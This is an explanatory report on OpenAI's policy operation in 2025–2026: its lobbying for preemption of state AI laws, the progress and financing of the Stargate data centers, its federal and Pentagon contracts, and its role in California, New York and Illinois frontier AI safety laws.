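# OpenAI's policy operation under the second Trump administration, 2025–2026

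## Who runs OpenAI's policy work, and what did it argue before 2025?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022. Its global affairs team asks government for power and permits for data centers, workable export rules, business from public agencies, and a say in the laws that govern its models. Chris Lehane, a Democratic operative who became known for his work in the Clinton White House, leads the team as chief global affairs officer. When Donald Trump began his second term on January 20, 2025, OpenAI had spent most of the previous two years arguing its case to Congress, the Biden administration and California. Several of its best-known requests to Trump date from before his return to office.

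Lehane still held the post in November 2026, when *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on his memo predicting that AI would be the top issue of the next presidential election. He had also been filling in as head of communications since January, and Jill Hazelbaker was due to start in that role in early December (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications*).

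### Makanju and the licensing proposal

Lehane's predecessor, Anna Makanju, spent eight years in the Obama administration, partly as an adviser to then-Vice President Biden, and later worked on technology regulation at Facebook and SpaceX, according to the Aspen Security Forum's speaker biography, *Anna Makanju*. After ChatGPT's release, she led what Lapowsky, in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, called an "educational road show and charm offensive" aimed at policymakers. A former Biden official remembered her as "a straight shooter" who cared about AI safety.

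The high point of that period was a Senate hearing in May 2023. Makanju sat behind OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as he proposed that the government license companies that develop large language models, the kind of AI that underlies ChatGPT. He also asked for independent audits. Licensing is one of the strongest tools a regulator can have, because it bars unlicensed companies from the activity entirely. Lawmakers called the approach "refreshing," but Altman has since backed away from it.

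### Lehane's route to the job

Lehane learned his trade in political damage control in the 1990s, when he and his colleague Mark Fabiani handled the Clinton White House's response to Whitewater, the investigation that grew out of the Clintons' property dealings. According to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of Lehane, they swamped reporters with documents, hoping nobody could condense them into a damaging story. The group also reports that he joined Airbnb in 2015 and rallied its hosts and customers against Proposition F, a San Francisco ballot measure that threatened the business. In 2022 he moved to Haun Ventures, a crypto investment firm.

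From there he helped create Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Fairshake spent against politicians hostile to crypto in 2024, and people in the industry credit Lehane with making Washington friendlier to crypto. He described his method openly in a talk at Amherst College, which Lapowsky quoted, saying that people who attack you should not do so "without having to pay some type of price," at least by having their motives exposed.

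Lehane knew Altman slightly from Altman's years at Y Combinator, the startup program that had backed Airbnb. He told Albergotti (2024), in *Sam Altman's political 'guru' on the US election*, that he got in touch again after ChatGPT took off, offering "some thoughts from the peanut gallery." This led to paid work, and by March 2024 he had been consulting for Altman for more than a year, according to a report by The Information that Kachwala (2024) relayed for Reuters in *Political veteran Chris Lehane nearing deal to join OpenAI, The Information reports*. His work included the crisis of November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and took him back five days later.

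Lehane joined OpenAI in early 2024 as vice president of public works. On August 30, the company told employees that he would be head of global policy, according to a New York Times article reprinted in The Star as *OpenAI, still haunted by its chaotic past, is trying to grow up* (2024). The Revolving Door Project dates his arrival to August, but that was when he was promoted. A former employee told Lapowsky that Makanju had moved against her will to a less prominent role. OpenAI declined to comment on personnel.

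### The fight over SB 1047

Nine days before that promotion, on August 21, 2024, OpenAI (2024) sent the California state senator Scott Wiener a letter opposing his bill SB 1047. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, signed it. The bill would have required developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, to set up safety protocols against harms such as chemical, biological or nuclear attacks. The state attorney general's office and a new Board of Frontier Models would have had enforcement duties.

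Kwon's main objection was that California, rather than the federal government, would do the regulating. He argued that federal agencies have the expertise on weapons risks, and that states competing for the same few specialists would only dilute it. He wanted federal policy instead of "a patchwork of state laws," and thought a federal approach would also help the United States set global standards and stay ahead of China. He also warned that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. He left the states narrower subjects, such as bias in hiring and deepfakes, plus the building of data centers and power plants.

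Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision of his bill, as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. He was nearly right, because although Kwon did single out the safety protocols and their enforcement, he objected to California running them rather than to their design. The federal alternative he could point to was limited to voluntary commitments by the companies, a handful of bills still before Congress, and Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which he called "landmark."

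Two of the federal bodies that Kwon named in the letter come up again and again in the company's later dealings with Trump:

- **OSTP**, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, advises the president and coordinates science and technology policy across agencies. It does not regulate AI companies. In early 2025 it gathered public comments for the AI Action Plan, the strategy that the Trump administration published that July.
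- **The US AI Safety Institute**, in the Commerce Department, worked with companies to test their models. Under Trump it became **CAISI**, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which still tests models with companies.

OpenAI continued to support the institute after the presidency changed and the institute was renamed CAISI. In the 2024 letter, Kwon endorsed a Senate bill to give the institute the backing of Congress. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) included a plan to strengthen CAISI as the government's main institution for frontier AI safety.

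Some of OpenAI's own staff disagreed with the company about SB 1047. In early September a group of them publicly signed an open letter urging Governor Gavin Newsom to support the bill, and Kwon sent a note telling employees they were free to sign. One former employee, speaking anonymously, told Lapowsky that longtime staff saw the bill as fairly light-touch and that the policy team had become "like a bulldog, attacking bills that people actually supported." Newsom vetoed the bill.

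OpenAI told Lapowsky that it had opposed SB 1047 before Lehane officially took on the policy role, and the dates confirm that it did so nine days earlier. He had already been at the company for months, though, so it is unclear from the dates whether he was involved in the decision.

### Preemption and the Economic Blueprint

Kwon had asked for federal rules instead of state ones. The strongest version of that request is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, but it gives Congress the power to legislate. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. He can use one to have the Justice Department challenge a state law in court, or to have an agency use powers Congress has already granted it, but he cannot use one to cancel a state statute. Preempting state AI laws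 therefore requires an act of Congress, and a company that wants preemption needs votes there even if the White House is friendly.

OpenAI explicitly asked for preemption on January 13, 2025, a week before the inauguration, in *AI in America*, which it called its Economic Blueprint. Lehane wrote the foreword. The paper proposed that the government set up a "defined, voluntary pathway" for developers of large language models to work with federal experts, including people with access to classified intelligence about threats. Together they would define tests, run them on the models and share what they learned. In return, the companies would get preemption from state regulation "on the types of risks that the same national security agencies would handle."

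Because of that last condition, the request would have covered a law like SB 1047 but not state rules on, say, deepfakes. Around the same time, Lehane told Brunswick Review, a consultancy's magazine, that states could pass targeted laws to protect children and to help people recognize AI-generated content. He said both Washington and the states had to help set the rules.

Still, OpenAI's position had changed considerably since May 2023, when Altman suggested a licensing system that would have required companies to get the government's permission. The Blueprint instead proposed letting companies volunteer for testing and receive relief from state law in return. OpenAI did propose that the federal government support standards and safeguards, but its plan included no binding federal rule to replace the state rules it would remove.

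The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) read the Blueprint that week as a political pivot, arguing that OpenAI now rejected the need for government oversight and was "borrowing the language of the right" to do so. The first claim is too strong, since the plan would have federal agencies test frontier models. The second is more plausible. OpenAI built the Blueprint around the story of the car industry, which Britain stunted with its Red Flag Act of 1865, requiring someone to walk ahead of each vehicle with a flag, while America cleared the way for it and took the lead. GZERO Media noted that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, as many other tech executives and companies had done.

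### What was old and what was new

OpenAI's infrastructure requests predate Trump's victory. On October 30, 2024, a week before the election, Albergotti published the interview in which Lehane called for "AI economic zones," where the government would fast-track new energy supply, and for a national policy on power transmission lines. Lehane estimated that the country would need 50 gigawatts for AI computing by 2030 and said that "under any scenario" this would take a partnership between companies and government. He also raised competition with China, which he framed as a choice between "democratic AI" and "autocratic AI." Lehane was offering these positions to whoever won, so they seem unlikely to have been tailored to Trump.

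On January 14, the day after the Blueprint came out, Biden signed an executive order to lease federal land for data centers. At a Politico event that day, Lehane praised the order as an attempt to shorten the wait before construction, according to Washington Technology's *US ‘has to win’ the AI innovation race, OpenAI exec says*. He hoped Trump would do more to speed up construction, on and off federal land, with incentives for states to take part. One of his ideas was to reserve some of the computing power for the states. He gave Brunswick Review the example of a one-gigawatt data center in Kansas that would set aside a quarter of its capacity for the state's universities to build an AI model for agriculture. A week after Biden's order, Altman joined Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a data center venture with a stated goal of $500 billion.

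The change is easier to see in how OpenAI talked about risk. In the October interview, Lehane still spoke proudly of Altman's 2023 Senate testimony. He said Altman had been the first major figure in the industry to say publicly that AI needed appropriate regulation, and called this "one of those real character reveals." By March 2025, when the White House was collecting comments for its AI Action Plan, Lehane was describing a "vibe shift." "Maybe the biggest risk here is actually missing out on the opportunity," he said in Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era*. He attributed the shift to experience, saying companies like OpenAI had grown "pretty comfortable" with releasing their models responsibly.

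That may be sincere, and part of the shift came before the election. By August 2024, when Biden was still president and Lehane was not yet in charge of policy, Kwon was already praising voluntary commitments in a letter that didn't call for licenses. But Lehane also told Axios that OpenAI's work was "intersecting with where the administration is going," which suggests the company was adjusting its pitch to its audience.

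In March 2025, Lehane proposed a stronger version of the Blueprint's trade, in which companies would volunteer for testing at a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute and in exchange get protection from liability under dozens of state AI laws. OpenAI's language had changed even more. In August 2024, Kwon had complained of a patchwork of state laws and asked for federal regulation to replace it. In its March proposals for the Action Plan, OpenAI asked for "the freedom to innovate" and warned that China stood to gain if American companies had to comply with "overly burdensome state laws."

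## What did Stargate and federal contracts give OpenAI and the administration?

Stargate let Trump announce a $500 billion investment on his first full day in office, and OpenAI gained his public backing for its data centers. Trump committed no federal money to the project. OpenAI's later government contracts were small compared with its spending on computing, but they brought its models into the nuclear weapons laboratories and, in 2026, onto the military's classified networks.

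### The White House announcement

On January 21, 2025, Trump appeared in the Roosevelt Room with Altman, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, and Larry Ellison of the cloud computing company Oracle. Trump said Stargate would create "over 100,000 American jobs almost immediately," according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. In OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the partners promised hundreds of thousands of jobs and a $500 billion investment over four years, starting with $100 billion "immediately."

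Stargate's partners described it as a new company with four initial equity funders: SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi. SoftBank was responsible for financing and OpenAI for operations, and SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, was chairman. Nvidia, Microsoft and the chip designer Arm joined as technology partners. The companies did not disclose how much each funder would pay, and they were still finalizing "definitive agreements."

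Construction began before Trump's second term. At the event, Ellison said data centers were already being built in Texas. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a page that the research group updates from satellite images, permits and company statements, land clearing at the Texas site had begun by May 2024, eight months before the event. Trump added his endorsement and promised to speed up the work, saying he would use emergency declarations to help the developers get the electricity they needed.

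Elon Musk, who was then advising Trump, objected within hours that the partners didn't have the money, and claimed that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Musk owned a competing AI company and was suing OpenAI, so he had reasons to disparage the project. Altman told him he was wrong and invited him to visit the site in Abilene, Texas, but a visit would only have shown that construction was real, which Musk hadn't disputed. Verdict reported at the time that the funding details remained unclear and that the partners were still looking for more investors.

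### Planned, financed and running

In an October 27 letter to OSTP, Lehane (2025) reported six Stargate sites, nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over the next three years. He wrote that OpenAI was on a clear path to "securing" the full $500 billion and 10 gigawatts by the end of the year, ahead of schedule.

But the measure of progress had changed since January, when the partners said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years and their statement gave no figure in gigawatts. The goal Lehane called close in October was to have commitments in place, which can happen years before anyone pays for a building or switches it on.

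The Financial News' *U.S. AI Data Center Project 'Stargate' Still Not Up and Running* (2026) cites a February 2026 report by The Information that disagreements among the partners had stalled the project for more than a year. That seems true of the joint company but not of the construction. Longport's *A year after the White House press conference*, from an investors' news feed, gives a plausible reason for the trouble: OpenAI looked for sites to build on its own, then found that financing them would be expensive. It was much cheaper for a tenant with better credit, such as Oracle, to sign the lease and pass the capacity on.

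At Stargate's Abilene site, the developer Crusoe built eight buildings on a campus owned by another company, Lancium, and leases them to Oracle, which runs the capacity for OpenAI, according to the data center directory Baxtel. Oracle also owns the chips. Stargate is now the name for a collection of such deals, in which OpenAI is mostly the customer.

Abilene is also the only site where Epoch AI estimates that computers are running. By September 10, Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts of power for the computers. Epoch AI estimated that the last two were running by November 1, which would bring the total to 824 megawatts. Counting cooling and other overhead, the finished campus needs about 1.2 gigawatts.

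The table uses that broader measure. The planned figures come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), an April survey of the seven US sites, and the status column includes later updates.

| Site | Planned power | Latest known status | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | About 0.9 GW delivered by September 2026; all of it running by November, on Epoch AI's estimate | Late 2026 |
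| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Under construction, October 2026 | Late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Under construction, September 2026 | Late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Nothing running, July 2026 | Late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Foundation work, April 2026 | Late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Foundation work, April 2026 | Late 2028 |
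| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared, April 2026 | Unknown |

Roughly a tenth of Stargate's planned capacity was running nearly two years after the announcement. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Abilene at $31.2 billion, well short of the $100 billion the partners said they would begin deploying immediately, but its estimate excludes any spending on unfinished sites. Most of the remaining capacity is due in the last months of Trump's term.

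OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but dropped the idea in March 2026. "We considered expanding it further," wrote OpenAI's Sachin Katti, but the company chose to put the capacity in other locations, according to TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*. Microsoft took the adjacent 900-megawatt site instead. In July, OpenAI announced a $30 billion, 3.2-gigawatt campus in Georgia. *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) described the project as coming with commitments to head off local opposition.

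A president can't easily clear several of the remaining obstacles. Lordstown has banned future data centers, and residents have fought the Michigan site. At least three of the seven sites will burn gas in their own power plants to avoid long waits for a grid connection, and those plants need state permits. Texas granted one for the Shackelford campus on November 19, 2026, allowing 620 gas engines, according to *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026). Gina Hinojosa, the state's governor-elect, had campaigned on pausing all data center permits until new safeguards were in place. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* argues that Stargate has been slower and more expensive than competitors' projects.

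The financed share is the hardest to determine because the partners have published no total for it. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment on February 27, including $30 billion from SoftBank, but that money was for the whole company, and its plans were growing faster than its funding. Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave investors a computing target of about $600 billion in February and $856 billion in July. Most of the plan therefore depended on money that OpenAI and its suppliers had yet to earn or borrow.

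### A federal site in Ohio

In Ohio, the government contributed a federal site as well as an endorsement. In March 2026 the Energy Department announced a partnership to develop a 10-gigawatt data center at a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, one of 16 federal sites it had listed for such projects the year before, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke at the groundbreaking alongside Son, Newsday (2026) reported.

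On August 17, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease with SB Energy, a SoftBank company that will own and operate the campus. The lease is for about 8 gigawatts of IT power, which would be nearly ten times what Abilene has. The campus lies partly on private land and partly on land the Energy Department controls, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease for 8GW Ohio AI Campus With Nvidia Backing* (2026).

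Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* that the campus's first 800 megawatts are due in 2028 and construction should last until 2032. OpenAI expects the project to create 35,000 construction jobs and 2,500 permanent ones. If a campus this size needs six years to create that many jobs, the 100,000 that Trump said would come "almost immediately" were never likely.

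The federal land is consistent with OpenAI's March 2025 proposals for the AI Action Plan, in which Lehane (2025) called for "AI Economic Zones" with faster permits. But Biden had already issued an order on leasing federal land in January 2025. Because both administrations supported the policy, it is weak evidence that OpenAI won a favor from the Trump administration.

### The "backstop" dispute

The administration would not guarantee OpenAI's debts. On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the government could help finance AI infrastructure, and spoke of a federal "backstop." With a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay lenders if the borrower can't, which makes credit cheaper for the borrower and shifts the risk to taxpayers.

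Friar withdrew the word that evening and said OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. The next day David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI, because if one leading company failed, others would take its place. Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, but acknowledged that it had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States.

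OpenAI's own submissions make the denial look narrower than it sounded. In the March proposals, Lehane had endorsed three ways to get enough capital into AI infrastructure, all of which he credited to the administration:

- A sovereign wealth fund or a similar investment vehicle.
- "Government offtake and guarantees," which would give the government computing power and show markets that demand would be there. Offtake is a commitment to buy what a project produces.
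- Tax credits, loans and other tools for "credit enhancement," meaning public support that makes lending to a project safer.

The guarantees in the second item could be promises to buy computing power rather than to repay lenders. The third is harder to explain away, because Lehane was writing about data centers and a loan guarantee is a standard form of credit enhancement. But he was arguing for the industry in general and did not ask for a guarantee on any OpenAI project.

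Lehane had been more careful in the October letter, which he sent nine days before Friar spoke. He asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers, to expand the supply of goods such as transformers and copper. For data centers he wanted a tax credit. He asked OSTP to work with Congress to extend the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, which already covered chip factories, to AI data centers and the servers inside them. He wrote that this would "lower the effective cost of capital."

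Altman's statement is consistent with that letter under a strict reading of "guarantees." But OpenAI wanted public money to make its data centers cheaper, and a tax credit costs the Treasury revenue even when the project succeeds. His claim that OpenAI had no federal guarantee is better supported.

When OpenAI needed a guarantor for the Ohio campus, it found a private-sector one in Nvidia, which agreed to support the first 4.25 gigawatts. If OpenAI abandons the lease and SB Energy has to sell the site at a loss, Nvidia will reportedly cover up to $105 billion of the difference. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* stresses that this is a contingent guarantee, not a commitment to spend that sum on construction. It still serves as a backstop, and Nvidia, which bears the risk, expects to sell the chips.

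### Selling to agencies

OpenAI's federal business started with the national laboratories. On January 30, 2025, nine days after the Stargate event, the company announced an agreement to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share it for work that included nuclear security. About a month later, 1,500 scientists tried OpenAI's tools at an event the company held with the Energy Department's laboratories.

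Lehane complained in the March submission that the government was hard to sell to. Cloud software needs a security approval called FedRAMP before agencies can use it, and Lehane wrote that this took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector. He asked for a faster route for AI tools and quicker security clearances for AI companies. He also asked for federal funding for custom models trained on classified data, since no commercial market exists for them.

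By October he was thanking the administration for "real progress" on FedRAMP, which had introduced a faster process and a priority track for AI. These changes matched what OpenAI had asked for, but any company selling AI to agencies would have wanted the same, and the sequence of events alone doesn't show whose request influenced the government.

In June 2025 OpenAI grouped its public sector work under the name OpenAI for Government. Its first contract under that name was with the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, for prototypes in both administration and "warfighting." The contract had a ceiling of $200 million, which news reports usually gave as its value. According to its June 16 contract notice, the department obligated, or legally committed to pay, just under $2 million at the time of the award, about 1 percent of the maximum.

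Even the full $200 million would be less than 0.2 percent of what OpenAI raised from investors the following February. A month after OpenAI's award, Anthropic, Google and Musk's xAI received contracts with the same ceiling. OpenAI gave mild examples of how its technology might be used, such as helping service members get health care and improving cyber defense, and it said that all uses had to follow its usage policies. It had loosened those policies in January 2024, when it removed a blanket ban on military use but kept one on developing weapons.

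In August, OpenAI agreed with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, to offer ChatGPT Enterprise to each federal executive agency for $1 for a year. OpenAI said it would not train its models on the agencies' data. It set the price low to gain users, who might be reluctant to switch once the year was up. Anthropic and Google soon made similar offers.

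### Classified work and the break with Anthropic

The October letter contained a bigger proposal, "Classified Stargate." Lehane argued that the government was running short of AI chips in its classified computing systems. He proposed that private investors and government partners build secure data centers for defense and intelligence work, so that agencies would depend less on the large cloud companies. He named no price, sites or customer. The plan would have made the government a long-term buyer of computing power, much like the offtake he had endorsed in March.

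OpenAI reached classified military networks during a dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose Claude models were already in use there. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk. Altman announced OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon that night.

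OpenAI said it had kept three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The Pentagon had just refused Anthropic two similar limits, so critics wanted to know what OpenAI's contract actually prohibited. The excerpts OpenAI published allowed use for "all lawful purposes" and tied the limits largely to existing laws and Pentagon policies. American law allows a good deal of surveillance, including through personal data that agencies buy from commercial brokers.

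OpenAI replied that the contract referred to those laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen the limits. It also said that the models would run only in the cloud, and so not on the weapons themselves, and that it would operate its own safety systems and keep staff with security clearances involved. These are real restrictions, but outsiders can't check how they work on a classified network.

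The criticism led OpenAI and the Pentagon to change their agreement. On March 2 Altman said they were adding an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, which would cover commercially bought data, and that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. He conceded that OpenAI had rushed the announcement and that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy." He also said that Anthropic should not be labeled a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon should offer it the same terms.

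## What did OpenAI ask for on state AI laws, and what did it get?

In 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government for relief from state AI laws, but it did not get it. Trump backed the idea and members of Congress drafted several versions, but at the end of November 2026 no federal statute overrode the state laws. By then the company had changed course. It had lobbied over frontier safety laws in California and New York, endorsed a stricter one in Illinois, and asked Congress for mandatory national rules.

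### The bargain of March 2025

The first proposal in Lehane's March 13 submission to OSTP, headed "Preemption," detailed the trade proposed in the Blueprint. AI companies would deal with the federal government through a single "front door" in the Commerce Department, "on a purely voluntary and optional basis." Officials would test models on secure federal premises and learn what the models could do. In return, the companies would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts and protection for any information they shared. They would also get "liability protections," including preemption of state rules on frontier model security. Lehane gave SB 1047 as an example of such a rule.

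Lehane justified this by citing "781 and counting" AI bills introduced in the states that year. The number makes the problem look bigger than it was, because most bills never become law, and the preemption he described, like the Blueprint's, would not have applied to many of those that do.

OpenAI conceded in a footnote that overriding state laws "will require an act of Congress." OSTP therefore couldn't grant the main request, but it could help put the request on the president's agenda.

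The AI policy analyst Dean Ball objected that no federal rules would replace the state ones. A Verge article from that month, reposted as *Openai trump proposal regulation*, noted that federal laws often preempt state laws, but that here there were "effectively no federal laws." The objection is a good one and also applied to the Blueprint. Lehane wanted the government to coordinate technical standards for frontier models, but no company would have had to meet them.

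Lehane pitched preemption more modestly in his October letter to OSTP. He no longer cited the number of state bills, and he asked for preemption only for companies that partner with CAISI, and only of state laws on "frontier model security and safety." He left child and teen safety, AI literacy and workforce development to the states, which he called "laboratories for democracy." The legal request had hardly changed, since the March version also limited preemption to participating companies, but OpenAI now said explicitly which state laws it could accept.

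### Four requests and their results

Preemption was one of several things OpenAI wanted from the Action Plan. The table compares four of the March requests with what followed.

| What OpenAI asked for | What the government did |
|---|---|
| Preemption of state rules on frontier model security | Trump endorsed a single federal standard in July 2025 and signed an order against state AI laws in December. Congress passed nothing. |
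| Three export tiers for AI chips, with more countries in the top tier | The Commerce Department scrapped the tiered rule in May 2025. |
| Support for fair use, the copyright doctrine OpenAI relies on to train models | The Action Plan left copyright out. At its launch, Trump said AI companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article. |
| Faster security approval for AI tools | FedRAMP introduced a faster process and a priority track for AI. |

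The administration's actions matched OpenAI's requests most clearly on FedRAMP. On exports, the administration abolished the Biden-era tiers, though OpenAI had asked it to amend them.

OpenAI's other requests are no better evidence of its influence than the one on FedRAMP. Google also asked OSTP for preemption and for copyright rules that allow training, and the administration was already hostile to AI regulation, so it may have needed little persuading.

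### Preemption in Congress and the White House

The first attempt at preemption failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, blames vague drafting and the awkward workarounds needed to fit the moratorium into a budget bill. The moratorium was much broader than OpenAI's request, because it would have restrained state regulation of AI in general, whether or not a company agreed to federal testing.

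Trump published the AI Action Plan later that month. The plan opposed giving federal money to states with "burdensome" AI rules but, as the American Action Forum noted, did not directly call for preemption. Trump went further in his launch speech, asking for "one commonsense federal standard that supersedes all states." Adam Thierer quoted that line approvingly in his testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*.

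Republicans then tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill but gave up in December, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Trump instead signed an executive order on December 11 directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

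The National Law Review gave OpenAI's footnote too much credit when it suggested, shortly before Trump signed the order, that the footnote might already have undermined the order's legal foundation. The footnote restated a familiar constitutional rule, and a company's letter doesn't bind courts. The order also partly avoided the problem by relying on lawsuits and funding conditions.

None of the administration's later moves produced a statute either. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists them:

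- In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, thought it better than a bare moratorium, but wrote that he couldn't support it because it overrode the most important state laws and put almost nothing in their place. Ball had raised much the same objection a year earlier.
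- In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

Colorado had already replaced its act by then. The Justice Department and Musk's xAI had both sued over the original, and in May the governor signed a weaker version before any court ruled. So the administration may be able to change state laws through pressure, even where it can't preempt them.

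The most serious attempt in Congress came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft of June 4 would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use AI. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal requirements that state attorneys general could still enforce. Large developers would have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day.

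The draft included binding federal rules, which answered Ball's objection. It did not satisfy ARI, whose president, Brad Carson, said the draft turned the floor under state legislation into "a federal ceiling." Twelve days later, more than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove the preemption. They included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

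OpenAI's Lehane (2026) called the draft "a productive step forward" and many of its provisions "worthy of support" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*.

On July 23 the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would exempt generally applicable laws, protections for minors and rules for businesses that deploy AI. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating their own bill, according to the privacy association IAPP.

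After the Democrats won the House, Trahan published a new outline of the bill on November 19. It was based on "floor preemption," under which federal rules would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. This is very different from what OpenAI asked for in 2025, because California could keep adding requirements and the company would have to follow them on top of the federal ones.

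### Reverse federalism

With Congress stuck, OpenAI tried to get its single standard from the states. Lehane described the strategy, which he calls reverse federalism, in a May 2026 Politico interview, *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. The plan is to get large states to pass similar AI laws, which then serve as a national standard until Congress adopts one. He modeled it on the tech industry's campaign for near-identical state privacy laws, which privacy advocates widely saw as giveaways to the industry.

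The strategy rests on three laws. OpenAI played a different part in each.

**California's SB 53**, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In September 2026, Lehane listed it among the laws that OpenAI "has supported." That claim needs qualification, because in an August 2025 letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane had asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and was already working with CAISI, so under its own proposal it would have met California's requirements almost automatically.

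Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, told Politico that OpenAI had worked consistently to weaken SB 53, as it had SB 1047. OpenAI had also subpoenaed him over his work on SB 53. Kwon defended the subpoena at the time, noting that Encode had backed Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he said raised questions about who was funding the group. Encode's support for the lawsuit might explain the questions about funding, but not why OpenAI wanted to know about Calvin's work on a state bill.

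**New York's RAISE Act** became law late in 2025. Calvin said that OpenAI watered it down, largely by pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to bring it close to California's law. Lehane said that he and his colleagues had been particularly successful in shaping both laws through the states' governors. The law's lead sponsor later ran for Congress, and Leading the Future, a super PAC network partly funded by OpenAI's president, spent heavily against him.

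**Illinois's SB 315** goes further by requiring independent third-party audits. OpenAI endorsed it in May 2026, shortly before the legislature passed it. Calvin had expected the company to fight the audits and was pleasantly surprised. He thought OpenAI's approach in Illinois looked like "a deliberate reset" after an "extremely reactive and haphazard" strategy.

Politico reported that the California and New York laws largely reflect OpenAI's preferences, after substantial input from its lobbyists. Newsom's spokeswoman called any suggestion that one stakeholder had engineered his decisions "a slap in the face" to the people who worked on them. Lehane and Calvin agree on very little, so the fact that both credit OpenAI with real influence is some evidence that it had it. But lobbyists have an incentive to look effective, as governors do to look independent. Lehane also admitted that these states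 were going to regulate anyway, and that only the kind of regulation was undecided.

In April 2026, a month before it endorsed the Illinois audits, OpenAI testified for a state bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. The bill would lapse if Congress passed overlapping legislation.

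### The June 2026 blueprint

On June 2, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal law that would build on the three state laws and require risk evaluations, annual audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Congress would then preempt state laws on the same frontier risks. OpenAI also opposed "blanket safe harbors" from liability, a change from 2025, when it had proposed liability protection as a reward for volunteering.

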